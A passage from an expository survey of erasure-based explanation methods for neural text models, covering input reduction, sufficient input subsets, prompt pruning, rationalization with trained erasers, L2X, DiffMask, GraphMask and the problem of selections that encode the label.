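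| SNLI | 85.7 | 85.7 | 1.50 | 2.20 |
| VQA | 61.6 | 61.5 | 2.30 | 2.87 |

The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on?" instead of "did", with a confidence of 0.52. Human accuracy on reduced questions rose from 31.7% to 51.6% in SQuAD and from 40.6% to 51.9% in VQA, but accuracy on neutral SNLI pairs fell slightly. People naturally do better with five words than with two, so the comparison with random cuts of the same length is more informative. Workers chose the reduced question over the random cut 62.8% of the time in SQuAD, up from 53.7%, but the VQA figure hardly changed.

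Longer remainders are also partly a direct result of the training, which penalised confidence on very short texts. Feng and colleagues checked this by training on randomly shortened texts of the same lengths, which did not make the remainders longer. The fragments that input reduction finds are apparently a specific weakness that training on short texts in general doesn't correct.

### Sufficient input subsets

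Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, developed a similar method but obtained much more sensible results. They look for a sufficient input subset, which is a minimal set of words S such that

f(y|x with everything outside S masked) ≥ τ

where τ is a confidence threshold chosen in advance. The search masks words one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the confidence least, until it has masked the whole text. It then restores words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the confidence reaches τ. Going all the way to the end matters because the confidence can fall below τ and later recover, and a search that stopped at the first fall would miss the smaller set.

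The search then masks the whole subset and repeats on the remaining words until they can no longer bring the probability to τ. This exposes redundancy that leave-one-out misses. Suppose τ is 0.90 and masking a word has the same effect as deleting it. For the invented review "superb acting and a wonderful score", the method would return "superb" and "wonderful" as two separate subsets, since either word alone keeps the probability above τ. Removing any word from a subset drops the probability below τ, although the search may miss a smaller subset.

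Carter and colleagues replaced each masked word's vector with an average vector, which keeps the other words in their original positions. They also excluded predictions that the model would make for a completely masked text, since no particular word could explain those. Input reduction doesn't exclude such predictions, so if a model's default label for an empty hypothesis is "contradiction", almost any leftover word will preserve that label.

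They tested the method on networks that rate aspects of beers from written reviews. For one review with a positive aroma rating, it found three separate subsets. Across many reviews, the subsets for a convolutional network, which detects short phrases, included "grapefruit mango pineapple" and "smell amazing wonderful". Some were only general praise such as "delicious" or "very nice", which suggests this network had trouble distinguishing praise for aroma from praise for taste. An LSTM trained on the same task relied more on combinations such as "complex aroma". A subset that was sufficient for one network was usually insufficient for the other.

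Why these remainders look so much better than "did" is hard to say, because the threshold, the average vectors and the choice of task all differ. The task alone probably doesn't explain it, since Feng and colleagues report that input reduction on sentiment analysis gave results similar to their main ones.

### What a nonsensical remainder shows

Feng and colleagues see a remainder like "did practice Super?" as evidence of a flaw in the model. In their view, the low leave-one-out score for "Broncos" was correct, because the model made little use of the word.

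The method may be at fault instead. A model can use a word when it is present and still reach the same answer without it. Later researchers gave the name hindsight bias to the error of treating such a word as unused. The fragments are also unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to them may reveal little about how it handles a real question. Hase and colleagues later proposed Parallel Local Search, which doesn't depend on one long chain of deletions. Deleting words can't show whether the model uses the team's name in the Broncos question, but replacing the name and asking where the Panthers practiced could. If the model still answered "Stanford University", it would be ignoring the name, whereas a switch to San Jose State would mean that it uses the name and that the reduction path is misleading.

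A third possibility is that the remainder, however odd it looks, accurately shows what is enough for the model. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) argue for this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, using experiments with images. They say that a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to people. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and kept only the 5% of pixels in each photograph that a backward search ranked highest. A network trained on whole photographs was 95.2% accurate on whole photographs and 94.8% accurate on these scattered pixels. Four people averaged 19.2% on the same kind of remainder, where guessing would give 10%.

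They then trained new networks on only the selected pixels. These reached 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, compared with 51.3% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the pixels carry real statistical patterns that hold across the dataset, and that a faithful explanation should include them even if they look like noise. They note that Feng and colleagues had not tested whether their word fragments also carried such patterns.

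The retraining result is strong evidence that the reduced images contain information about the label, but weaker evidence about where in the images that information is. The original network's predictions guided the choice of pixels in both the training and test images, so the new networks could have learned to identify the class from the positions of the remaining pixels rather than their colors. Existing networks had not been trained on reduced images and could not have learned to do this, and they did badly. When one network chose the pixels, a second network of the same design, trained separately on whole images, classified only 25.8% of the reduced images correctly.

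The word fragments transferred much better. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced SNLI hypotheses to a network with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Some of the fragments probably carry real signals, because certain words in SNLI are known to go with particular labels, such as "outdoors" with entailment. Carter and colleagues would then be right about some fragments and Feng and colleagues about others, such as "did", which is unlikely to be a real signal about Tesla's spending. In either case, the fact that a fragment is enough for a prediction doesn't show that the model relied only on that fragment when it had the whole text.

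### Pretrained transformers

The 2018 experiments used recurrent or convolutional networks. Transformers, which first learn from large amounts of general text, soon replaced them. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tested a transformer called RoBERTa by deleting the half of the tokens with the lowest gradient scores, all at once. The model made the same prediction for 69% to 83% of the shortened texts, depending on the dataset, while random guessing would match 33% or 50%. Crowd workers judged 86% of a sample of these texts meaningless. The model's average confidence stayed above 92% across all the ways Gupta and colleagues scrambled or cut the texts.

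The problem clearly persisted, but this is a milder test than input reduction, which often removes all but a word or two. An ungrammatical text can also still reveal its label, since half of a film review will often include a word of praise or criticism. Some examples don't, such as "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise", which became "a–n won do to franchise" and gives no hint of the label. Gupta and colleagues found that a model could learn to recognise and reject meaningless inputs without losing accuracy on normal ones, which agrees with the success of the entropy training.

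### Prompts pruned to gibberish

For a large language model, a reduction can require that the shortened prompt produce exactly the same text as the original. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) deleted tokens one at a time from 208 Wikipedia passages, as long as Pythia-6.9B's continuation of about eight tokens stayed identical. On average, they could delete 61% of the tokens, often leaving what they describe as telegraphic text or an unstructured list. They almost always had to keep the last token. With OLMo-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, they could still delete about 54%.

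These passages may have been unusually easy to shorten, because Rakotonirina and colleagues kept only those whose continuation they could also trigger with a machine-generated prompt of ten tokens. Still, reproducing a whole phrase is much harder than keeping the same label out of three, so the result is good evidence that the effect extends to language models.

Pruning can improve a prompt. In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) shortened prompts that contain worked examples of a task. Their program, PromptQuine, makes copies of a prompt, deletes between one and four random tokens from each, keeps the copies that perform best on a small set of test questions, and repeats. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average accuracy on six classification tasks rose from 69.6% to 77.5% while the prompts became 53% shorter. In another experiment, an older model, InstructGPT, solved 81.5%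 of a set of arithmetic problems with a fluent instruction to reason in steps and 86.7% with "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer".

Unlike input reduction, Wang and colleagues' method searches for a prompt that works better on many questions, so the result doesn't explain any answer that the original prompt produced. It does show that models can follow ungrammatical fragments reliably, which counts against the idea that their responses to such text are always arbitrary. The gains depended on formatting details, and pruned prompts built from three slightly different templates scored from 60.8% to 75.1% on SNLI.

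Wang and colleagues also tried deleting tokens in order of their gradient scores, computed once for the full prompt. With GPT-2, accuracy rose and fell erratically as they deleted more tokens, which would be expected if each deletion changes the rankings. The best prompts found this way were still close to those from one-at-a-time pruning on two of three datasets. Removing fewer tokens is easier. In *FrugalPrompt* (2025), removing the 20% of tokens with the lowest scores from a small separate model preserved most language models' performance on four tasks. One-at-a-time pruning can take 10 to 48 hours for a long prompt, according to *DiffuMask* (2026), which uses a trained model to mask many tokens in parallel in about a minute. Its shortened prompts again gave higher accuracy than the full ones.

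Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, return to the original requirement that the output stay the same. They use delta debugging, a method from software testing that removes large chunks first and then progressively smaller ones. Their 1,749-character prompt taught a model to translate programming requests into logical formulas. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, they could remove an average of 65% of the prompt and still get matching formulas for two test inputs. For Llama-3.3-70B, they could remove 87%, which left about 29 tokens. Labels such as "P1" and "C1" survived more often than notes on how the examples related to each other.

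Those 29 tokens worked much less well on the other five models, averaging below 50% accuracy. A remainder of about 90 tokens from the much smaller Gemma-2-9B averaged 97%. Alfageeh and colleagues think the shortest remainders omit information that their source model can supply but other models still need. This is only one prompt, and the largest models of 2026 may behave differently. But if the pattern holds, the smallest remainder is better evidence of what one model can fill in than of which parts of the prompt the task requires.

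## Training a model to predict which tokens can be erased (2016 to 2020)

Input reduction and the search for sufficient input subsets start over with every text, and a long text can need hundreds of runs of the model. Researchers can instead train an eraser once on many texts, and it can then propose a selection of tokens for a new text in a single pass, an approach called amortization. Li and colleagues' eraser already worked this way, but it tried to change the prediction, while most others try to preserve it.

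### A classifier with a built-in eraser

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, made the eraser part of the classifier. One network reads the whole text and decides which words to keep. A second network, the predictor, receives only those words and makes the prediction. Nobody tells the system which words to keep. It learns from the correct ratings by minimising

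cost = squared prediction error + λ₁ × words kept + λ₂ × switches between keeping and dropping

The second term keeps the selection short, and the third discourages choosing scattered words, as does the penalty in Li and colleagues' eraser. Both groups also estimated the gradient from randomly sampled selections.

Lei and colleagues tested the system on beer reviews averaging 145 words, with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In about 1,000 of the reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence describes. The table gives the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. Each method selected about 13% of the text for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate.

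| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear classifier's strongest words | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| built-in eraser | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

Predictions from the selected words were nearly as accurate as the best ones from full reviews. A second task was to find similar questions on a forum for Ubuntu users. A selection of about 12% of the words in the question body had a retrieval score of 54.6, slightly better than the 53.0 for the full body. The titles users had written scored 60.0.

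The percentages in the table measure plausibility, since they compare the selections with human labels. The design makes the selections somewhat faithful, because a word that never reaches the predictor can't affect its calculation. However, the eraser processes every word, and its choice of which words to keep can itself reveal the label.

Training two networks together can also go wrong in a simpler way, which *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls interlocking. Suppose a text has two sentences, and the first is better evidence for the label. If the eraser starts by selecting the second, the predictor learns to read only second sentences. In the paper's example, the loss is then 2, and it would be 1 if both networks used the first sentence. If only the eraser switches to the first sentence, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor has never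 learned from such sentences. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20. Neither network can reduce the loss by switching alone, so both stay with the worse sentence. The paper proposes adding a second predictor that receives all the sentences, weighted by the eraser's probabilities. This predictor learns something about every sentence during training, and the researchers discard it afterwards.

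### Choosing k words to explain an existing model

A classifier with a built-in eraser explains only its own predictions, so explaining an already trained classifier without changing it requires a different method. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) proposed one called L2X. The user chooses a number k, and L2X looks for the k words in each text that carry the most information about the classifier's output.

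Measuring that information exactly would require knowing how the classifier's output varies across all texts that share the same k words. L2X instead trains a second network g to predict the output from the selected words, with the vectors of all other words set to zero. The eraser and g learn together by maximising the average over the training texts of

sum over labels y of f(y|x) × log g(y|selected words)

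The original classifier, f, supplies the targets but never receives an erased text during training. To select words, L2X gives each word a score, adds random noise, and converts the noisy scores into weights that fall almost entirely on one word. It does this k times and keeps each word's largest weight. These weights vary smoothly with the scores, so the eraser can be trained with ordinary gradient methods. After training, the eraser ranks a text's words in one pass, whereas LIME runs the classifier thousands of times for each text.

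Chen and colleagues tested L2X on film reviews averaging 231 words, selecting ten words from each (k = 10). When they gave the original classifier only those ten words, it predicted the same label as for the full text on over 90% of the reviews. Crowd workers who saw the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time. When L2X selected a single sentence to explain a different classifier, the corresponding figures were about 84% and 77%.

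The check with the original classifier is important because L2X's training depends on g. Covert and colleagues point out that L2X implicitly trains a surrogate for the original model. Its selections maximise information in the intended sense only if the original model's probabilities match the true ones and g's probabilities are correct for every selection. Otherwise, the eraser may select words that work better for g than for f. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) nevertheless classifies L2X as explaining a fixed classifier, because the targets come from that classifier.

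### Hindsight bias

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, introduced a different kind of eraser, called Differentiable Masking or DiffMask. They wanted to avoid the computation that searching requires, and they argued that even a perfect search gives misleading explanations.

Their main example is a network that reads a sequence of up to ten digits and decides whether one digit occurs more often than another. For instance, the sequence 8 3 8 1 8 5 has more 8s than 1s, so the correct answer is yes. An exact search for the smallest set of digits sufficient for that answer keeps a single 8, because a sequence containing one 8 and no 1s gives the same answer. But the network must have taken account of all the 8s and 1s, because it was right over 99% of the time and could not have memorised the more than ten billion possible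 sequences from a training set of about 10,000.

De Cao and colleagues call this error hindsight bias. A better search wouldn't fix it, because the single 8 is already the correct solution to the search problem.

The same thing happens in question answering. De Cao and colleagues returned to the question about where the Broncos practiced, this time letting the search erase tokens from both the question and the passage. It kept only the answer, "Stanford University", which left the model no other answer to mark.

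### How Differentiable Masking works

DiffMask's eraser reads the hidden states of the model that it explains. Its makers choose a layer ℓ, counting the word vectors as layer 0, and train the eraser as follows:

1. Run the model on the full text, and record its output y and the hidden states at each layer.
2. At every layer from 0 to ℓ, use a small classifier to give each token a vote of 1 (keep) or 0 (erase), based on its word vector and its hidden state at that layer.
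3. Multiply each token's votes together. The result, z, is 0 if any layer voted to erase the token.
4. Replace the vector of each erased token with a learned vector b, called the baseline.
5. Run the model on the altered text, and compare its new output ŷ with y.

Step 4 uses the formula

new vector of token i = zᵢ × original vector of token i + (1 − zᵢ) × b

De Cao and colleagues used training to find a vector b that works as a neutral substitute across all the texts. They avoided vectors of zeros because a zero vector may also carry information in the network. Training changes only the small classifiers and b, not the original model. Explaining a new text requires only the first three steps.

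The three designs differ in what the eraser reads and which network judges its selections:

| | Lei and colleagues | L2X | DiffMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser's input | full text | full text | hidden states of the original model |
| Network that receives the erased text in training | predictor trained with the eraser | surrogate trained with the eraser | original model, frozen |
| Training target | correct label | original model's output | original model's output |
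| Control on length | fixed penalty per word | fixed number of words | fewest tokens within a tolerance |

### Erasing as much as the tolerance allows

DiffMask minimises the number of tokens kept, on condition that the output barely changes. This number is the count of non-zero values in the mask, called its L0 norm. De Cao and colleagues measured the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is 0 when the outputs before and after erasure are identical and grows as they differ more. They required D ≤ m, where m is a tolerance chosen in advance.

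Training with a strict condition is difficult, so they used a standard technique called Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the condition into a price. The training looks for the eraser and baseline that minimise

sum over texts of [tokens kept + λ × (D − m)]

while adjusting λ in the opposite direction. If the outputs have changed too much, λ rises and preserving them becomes more important. If the change is within the tolerance, λ falls and the eraser can remove more tokens. Lei and colleagues had to fix the price of a word and see how accurate the predictions turned out. De Cao and colleagues fix the acceptable change in output and see how many tokens remain.

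The tolerances were fairly generous, with m set to 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for question answering. For a classifier with two labels, a divergence of 0.5 would allow the probability of the predicted label to fall from 0.98 to about 0.55. Because a single λ is used for the whole dataset, the condition applies only on average, so the output for some texts can change by more.

### Hard Concrete gates

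Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their eraser to make yes-or-no choices about what to erase. DiffMask instead uses Hard Concrete gates, which *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) introduced to remove weights from a network during training.

A gate is a random number from 0 to 1. To produce one, the method draws a number u at random between 0 and 1 and computes

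s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + γ) / τ)

The sigmoid function converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The small classifier supplies γ, and a higher value makes the gate more likely to stay open. The constant τ controls how strongly the results cluster near the two ends. The next step stretches the range of s so that it extends below 0, and any negative value becomes exactly 0. With De Cao and colleagues' settings, τ is 0.2 and the stretched range runs from −0.2 to 1. If γ is 0, three draws might give:

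| u | s | After stretching | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.12 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The gate can therefore be exactly 0, which removes the token completely. For these settings, the probability that it isn't 0 is approximately sigmoid(γ + 0.32), which is 0.06 when γ is −3, 0.58 when γ is 0 and 0.995 when γ is 5. De Cao and colleagues started training with γ near 5, so almost every gate was open. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of open gates, which varies smoothly with γ, so training can reduce it gradually.

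A gate of 0.40 mixes the token's vector with the baseline, and even a very small value may let some information through. DiffMask therefore scores each token by the probability that its gate isn't exactly 0.

A variant of the method erases hidden states instead of input tokens. At a chosen layer, a small classifier decides from each hidden state whether to replace it with that layer's baseline, and the model then recomputes all later layers. This variant doesn't multiply votes across layers. It tests where the network stores the information it needs, while erasing input tokens tests which parts of the text it needs.

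### Tests with a known answer

De Cao and colleagues could work out what a correct explanation of the digit-counting network should be. The network first combines each digit with the two digits in the question into a hidden state of two numbers, then reads these states in order. When plotted, the states of digits that appear in the question formed clusters separate from all the others. The later part of the network must therefore be counting those states, so a correct explanation should divide the importance equally among them.

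DiffMask matched this standard, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.00. This is another measure of how much two distributions differ, with a maximum of about 0.69. Exact search and integrated gradients both scored 0.27. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. Two methods that add noise to the network's states scored 0.18 and 0.24.

De Cao and colleagues also tested whether Hard Concrete gates can find the smallest sufficient set. They turned off amortization and fitted a separate set of gates to each sentence, using a small sentiment classifier and sentences of up to 25 words. They then compared the results with an exact search. The gates found an optimal set for 33% of the sentences, compared with 9% for reinforcement learning. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall to measure agreement with the exact solution,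 was 81 for the gates and 74 for reinforcement learning.

This shows that the gates are better at optimising, although they still missed the optimum for two thirds of these short sentences. It doesn't show that the explanations are more faithful, because De Cao and colleagues consider the exact solutions prone to hindsight bias, and matching them more closely means reproducing that bias more accurately.

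### What remained in BERT's inputs and hidden states

De Cao and colleagues then applied the full method to BERT, a transformer. On film reviews, BERT's F1 score for sentiment was 37.9% with complete inputs, 38.3% with 46.3% of the tokens masked, and 38.9% with 67.6% of the hidden states masked. Masking didn't lower the F1 score, but individual predictions may have changed, especially as so many of the original ones were wrong. Five erasers trained from different random starting points gave similar scores, with standard deviations of 0.05 for tokens and 0.03 for hidden states on a scale from 0 to 1.

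The eraser usually kept adjectives and nouns and removed determiners, pronouns and punctuation. It also removed the special markers that BERT adds at the start and end of a text, but it almost always kept their hidden states. BERT's final classifier reads only the start marker's last hidden state, so this state has to matter. DiffMask ranked it highest in 99% of cases, compared with 71% for one of the methods that add noise. The different results for tokens and hidden states make sense if BERT doesn't need the markers as input but uses their positions to collect information from the rest of the sentence.

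For question answering, De Cao and colleagues used a 24-layer BERT and the SQuAD dataset. With erasers that read higher layers, more than 95% of the tokens could go and BERT would still give its original answer around 90% of the time or more. The average layer at which the eraser dropped a token depended on the kind of word:

- It dropped conjunctions at the word vectors and prepositions at the first layer.
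- It kept proper nouns until after layer 14.
- It usually kept punctuation until after layer 17, perhaps because sentence boundaries help to locate an answer.
- It kept words in the question longer than words in the passage.

In the Broncos example, DiffMask kept words from the question, the word for practicing in both sentences and the names that could be answers. It dropped "Santa Clara Marriott", the hotel where the team stayed, only at layers 13 to 16. This seems a more believable account of how BERT answers the question than "Stanford University" alone, but a believable account may still be wrong, and De Cao and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their point.

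When BERT answered incorrectly, the eraser kept the words of the correct answer about 60% of the time. De Cao and colleagues suggest that BERT still gave that answer some probability. The training objective supports this reading because it trains the eraser to preserve BERT's whole output, not only its top answer. If the correct answer had a substantial probability, erasing its words would have changed the output.

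### Does amortization cure hindsight bias?

De Cao and colleagues argue that amortization overcomes hindsight bias. A search can tailor its selection to one text after seeing the output, whereas DiffMask has to use the same rule for every text, based only on hidden states up to the chosen layer.

But the objective still rewards the smallest selection that preserves the output. An eraser that could count the digits itself would learn to keep one 8 whenever the 8s were ahead, and could erase everything otherwise. Amortization alone wouldn't prevent this, however many sequences the eraser trained on. L2X is also amortized, and its eraser reads the whole text, so it could in principle work out the answer first and then choose words that support it.

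The digit-counting network happens to make such a strategy impossible. Each hidden state that the eraser reads comes from the question and a single digit, so every 8 in a sequence has the same state. The small classifiers read one state at a time, so they can't keep one 8 while erasing another or tell whether there are more 8s or 1s. They can preserve the answer for every sequence only by keeping all the 8s and 1s, so the perfect score follows almost directly from the network's design. The score confirms that restricting what the eraser can read works, but it is little evidence about networks whose hidden states contain more information.

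In BERT, every layer combines information from the whole text. By the upper layers, a token's hidden state may reflect the answer, so an eraser that reads it has some of the same hindsight as a search. De Cao and colleagues treat this as a strength, because it shows what information is available to the network at each layer. Their interpretation has the same weakness as the classifiers that recover tense from hidden states. If an eraser can predict from layer 14 that the hotel is unnecessary, the information must be present there, but BERT may not use it to disregard the hotel. Multiplying the votes also means that a token erased at one layer can never return at a higher one, so the number of tokens kept can only fall or stay the same from layer to layer, regardless of what the network does.

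If amortization prevents the bias, removing amortization should bring the bias back. When De Cao and colleagues removed it for hidden states in the sentiment model, every hidden state at every layer was erased. But they had also let the method learn a new baseline vector for each sentence, and such a vector can supply the right output by itself, which makes the real hidden states unnecessary. When they removed the learned baseline too, no clear pattern appeared. The experiment shows the danger of fitting a baseline to one text, but it doesn't isolate the effect of amortization. In the Broncos example, the version without amortization resembled exact search, which is more direct evidence of that effect, but only for one question.

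### Erasing edges in graph networks

*Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) provides a cleaner comparison, though it isn't an independent replication, because all three authors also worked on DiffMask. Their method, GraphMask, explains graph neural networks, in which nodes send messages to each other along edges. In a question-answering network, for example, the nodes might be mentions of people and places. A small classifier uses each message and the states of the two nodes to determine whether to replace the message with a learned baseline.

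The test task was again a counting problem. A central node has 6 to 12 edges of different colors, and the network decides whether one color is more common than another. A correct explanation keeps all the edges of the two compared colors and no others. Precision is the percentage of kept edges that should have been kept, and recall is the percentage of the correct edges that the method kept.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
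|---|---|---|---|
| exact search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, trained across examples | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Training across examples raised recall from 26.2% to 100%, which is good evidence that amortization helped on this task. But edges of the same color carried identical messages, so the eraser again could not distinguish them. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also trained an information bottleneck, which replaces parts of the network with noise, across examples and prevented it from reading later layers, yet its F1 score was only 52.6. Amortization and blocking access to later layers were therefore not enough by themselves, and the type of gate and replacement probably matter as well.

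Schlichtkrull and colleagues also tested a real question-answering network with three layers. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, and accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 58.6%. About half of the kept edges were in the bottom layer. Without amortization, 91.0% of the kept edges were in the top layer and only 0.4% in the bottom one. To check which layer mattered more, they removed each layer's edges in turn. Removing the bottom layer's edges lowered accuracy to 33.1%, while removing the top layer's lowered it only to 52.0%.

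This result supports the amortized version and, unlike the counting task, involves a network with a realistic task. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues masked every edge in all three layers, accuracy was 45.2%, higher than with only the bottom layer's edges removed. This is probably because masking replaces each message with a learned baseline, whereas removing the edges gives the network an input unlike those it was trained on. Some of the fall to 33.1% would then reflect this disruption rather than the loss of useful information.

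Earlier researchers had removed all the coreference edges, which link different expressions for the same thing, and concluded that they added little. GraphMask kept some of these edges, and only 2.3% of the ones it kept connected mentions with matching text, compared with 32.4% of coreference edges in the whole dataset. The network apparently used them mainly where simple text matching failed, and such cases are easy to miss in an average over the whole dataset.

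Repeated training gave fairly consistent selections. Across five random starting points, agreement on which edges to keep (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.65 for question answering, and 0.74 and 0.79 for two networks that identify who did what to whom in a sentence. Each training step took at most twice as long as a step of training the network itself.

### Criticism and later versions

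*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) criticises both main ways of training an eraser. A predictor trained together with the eraser can learn to infer the label from which words are kept, which is a risk for L2X. A frozen predictor can't learn to do this, but it receives erased texts unlike anything in its training data. DiffMask faces the second problem because its predictor is frozen. Its learned baseline should reduce the disruption, but the baseline is trained to preserve the model's output, not to make the altered texts resemble real ones.

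*VISION DIFFMASK* (2023) adapted the method to image transformers by masking square patches instead of tokens. It also introduced a task to test faithfulness, on which it gave faithful explanations more consistently than the alternatives. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (2023) used a version called DiffMask+ to find the parts of a language model that contribute to gender bias. DiffMask+ learns a single mask for the whole dataset, so that it identifies one set of components to retrain. Ranking the components separately would have ignored how they work together, and adding them one at a time would have required retesting all of them at each step.

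When one mask is used for a whole task, the eraser can't tailor its selection to a single input. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) also uses one mask per task, and addresses two practical problems with earlier trained masks, including those based on Hard Concrete gates. Their penalty on the number of items kept makes training unstable and needs careful tuning, and a researcher who wants masks of several sizes must train each one separately.

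Their method has no such penalty. It gives each component of the model a score and, at every training step, picks a random number k of components to keep. The gate for each component is

gate = sigmoid(score + c)

where c is a constant chosen so that the gates add up to k. As k increases, every gate opens further, so the smaller selections fit inside the larger ones like Russian dolls. Training produces a single ranking from which researchers can take a selection of any size.

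On a public benchmark for finding the components behind a model's behavior, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next best entry. This doesn't mean that the method is nearly three times as faithful, because the scores have no upper limit: a reduced model can favor the right answer by more than the full model does. Two older kinds of trained mask needed about 50 times as much computation to cover the same range of sizes. Unlike DiffMask, the new method ranks components for a task as a whole, so it can't show why the model treated one input differently from another.

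## When the choice of tokens gives away the answer (2019 to 2025)

When an eraser passes part of a text to a predictor, the predictor receives both the kept tokens and the information that the eraser kept only those. If this selection gives more information about the label than the tokens themselves do, it is encoding the label. Someone who reads only the highlighted tokens will then misunderstand how the system reached its answer.

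### Two simple codes

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, described two codes that an eraser and a predictor could learn when they train together. Suppose there are two labels, and the eraser can identify the right one from the full text. In the first code, the eraser would keep only the first word of every text with one label and only the last word of every text with the other, and the predictor would learn to infer the label from the word's position. In the second, the eraser would keep a full stop from each positive text and a comma from each negative one.

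Both codes would do very well in the training that Lei and colleagues used, because the predictions are accurate and the selections are almost as short as possible. But neither a comma nor a first word explains anything. Yu and colleagues call this failure "degeneration".

A code can also look like nothing more than a poor explanation. Yu and colleagues trained Lei and colleagues' system on short passages about the appearance of beers and strictly limited how much text it could keep. It tended to keep color words. From a positive passage that mentioned a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it kept only "dark-brown/black color". Yu and colleagues suspect that the two networks had divided the color words into a positive group and a negative group. The system was 76.4% accurate, against 82.3% for a classifier that read the full passages, and they take this gap as a sign that the code worked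 less well on new text. The gap is suggestive but not conclusive, because color may be real but weak evidence of how good a beer looks, which would also lower accuracy.

### A predictor for the remaining words

If the eraser keeps only a comma, the real evidence must still be among the words it left out. Yu and colleagues therefore added a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from those remaining words. The eraser pays an extra cost of

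max(predictor's loss − complement predictor's loss + h, 0)

where h is a margin chosen in advance. With h = 0.3, a predictor's loss of 0.20 and a complement predictor's loss of 0.25 give a cost of 0.25. If the complement predictor's loss rises to 0.60, the cost is zero. The eraser can lower this cost by moving real evidence out of the remaining words and into the selection.

Yu and colleagues also tried an eraser that first predicts the label and then uses its prediction to choose the words. This should improve accuracy, but it also makes it easier to learn a code in which the choice of words signals the label. The table shows the results on passages about appearance. The erasers kept about eight words, and a classifier given the full text was 87.1% accurate.

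| Eraser | Accuracy from kept words (%) | Accuracy from remaining words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| same, with complement predictor | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| eraser that predicts the label first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| same, with complement predictor | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The third row shows the result we would expect if the choice of words were a code for the answer. The kept words predicted the answer as well as the full text did, but the words left out did nearly as well. On longer reviews that covered several aspects of each beer, only 68.4% of the words this eraser selected matched the passages that people had marked. Adding the complement predictor raised this to 85.7%.

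The remedy helped, but an accuracy of 73.6% from the remaining words is still far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the difference may be due to redundancy, since a passage can contain more praise than fits into eight words. Two people who saw only the remaining words guessed the sentiment correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the original system.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, proposed a different remedy for the punctuation code. One eraser is trained to select evidence of a positive label from positive texts, and another to select evidence of a positive label from negative texts. A third network is trained to tell their selections apart. If the first eraser chose full stops, the second could easily choose them too, and the third network couldn't tell the selections apart. The first eraser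 does better by choosing words that negative texts seldom contain. The paper's proof assumes that, among texts with the same label, each word occurs independently of the others, which isn't true of real sentences. The proof also covers only which words an eraser chooses, not their positions.

### Why one feature can be enough

Jethani and colleagues showed that these codes follow from the training objective. In the methods they studied, the eraser and predictor together maximise the average of

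log q(y|selected features) − λ × R(number of selected features)

where q is the predictor's probability for the label, and the penalty R grows with each feature kept. One such method is INVASE, which decides separately for each feature whether to keep it. L2X fits the same pattern, except that it has a fixed limit k in place of the penalty.

Jethani and colleagues proved that if the input completely determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution to this objective never keeps more than one feature. With 784 features, for example, there are 784 ways to keep exactly one, so each label can be assigned its own position. The eraser can determine the label from the whole input and keep the feature at that label's position. The predictor can then identify the label from the position alone, without using the feature's value. Its predictions are already perfect,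 so keeping a second feature would increase the penalty without improving them.

A similar code can convey how uncertain the label is. There are 5,051 ways to keep two tokens or fewer from a text of 100 tokens, which is enough to give the predictor the probability of a positive label in steps of about 0.0002.

The proof describes the best possible solution, which training might never reach. But L2X came close to it on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. When L2X could keep only one pixel per image, its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network given all the pixels.

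### Features that decide which others matter

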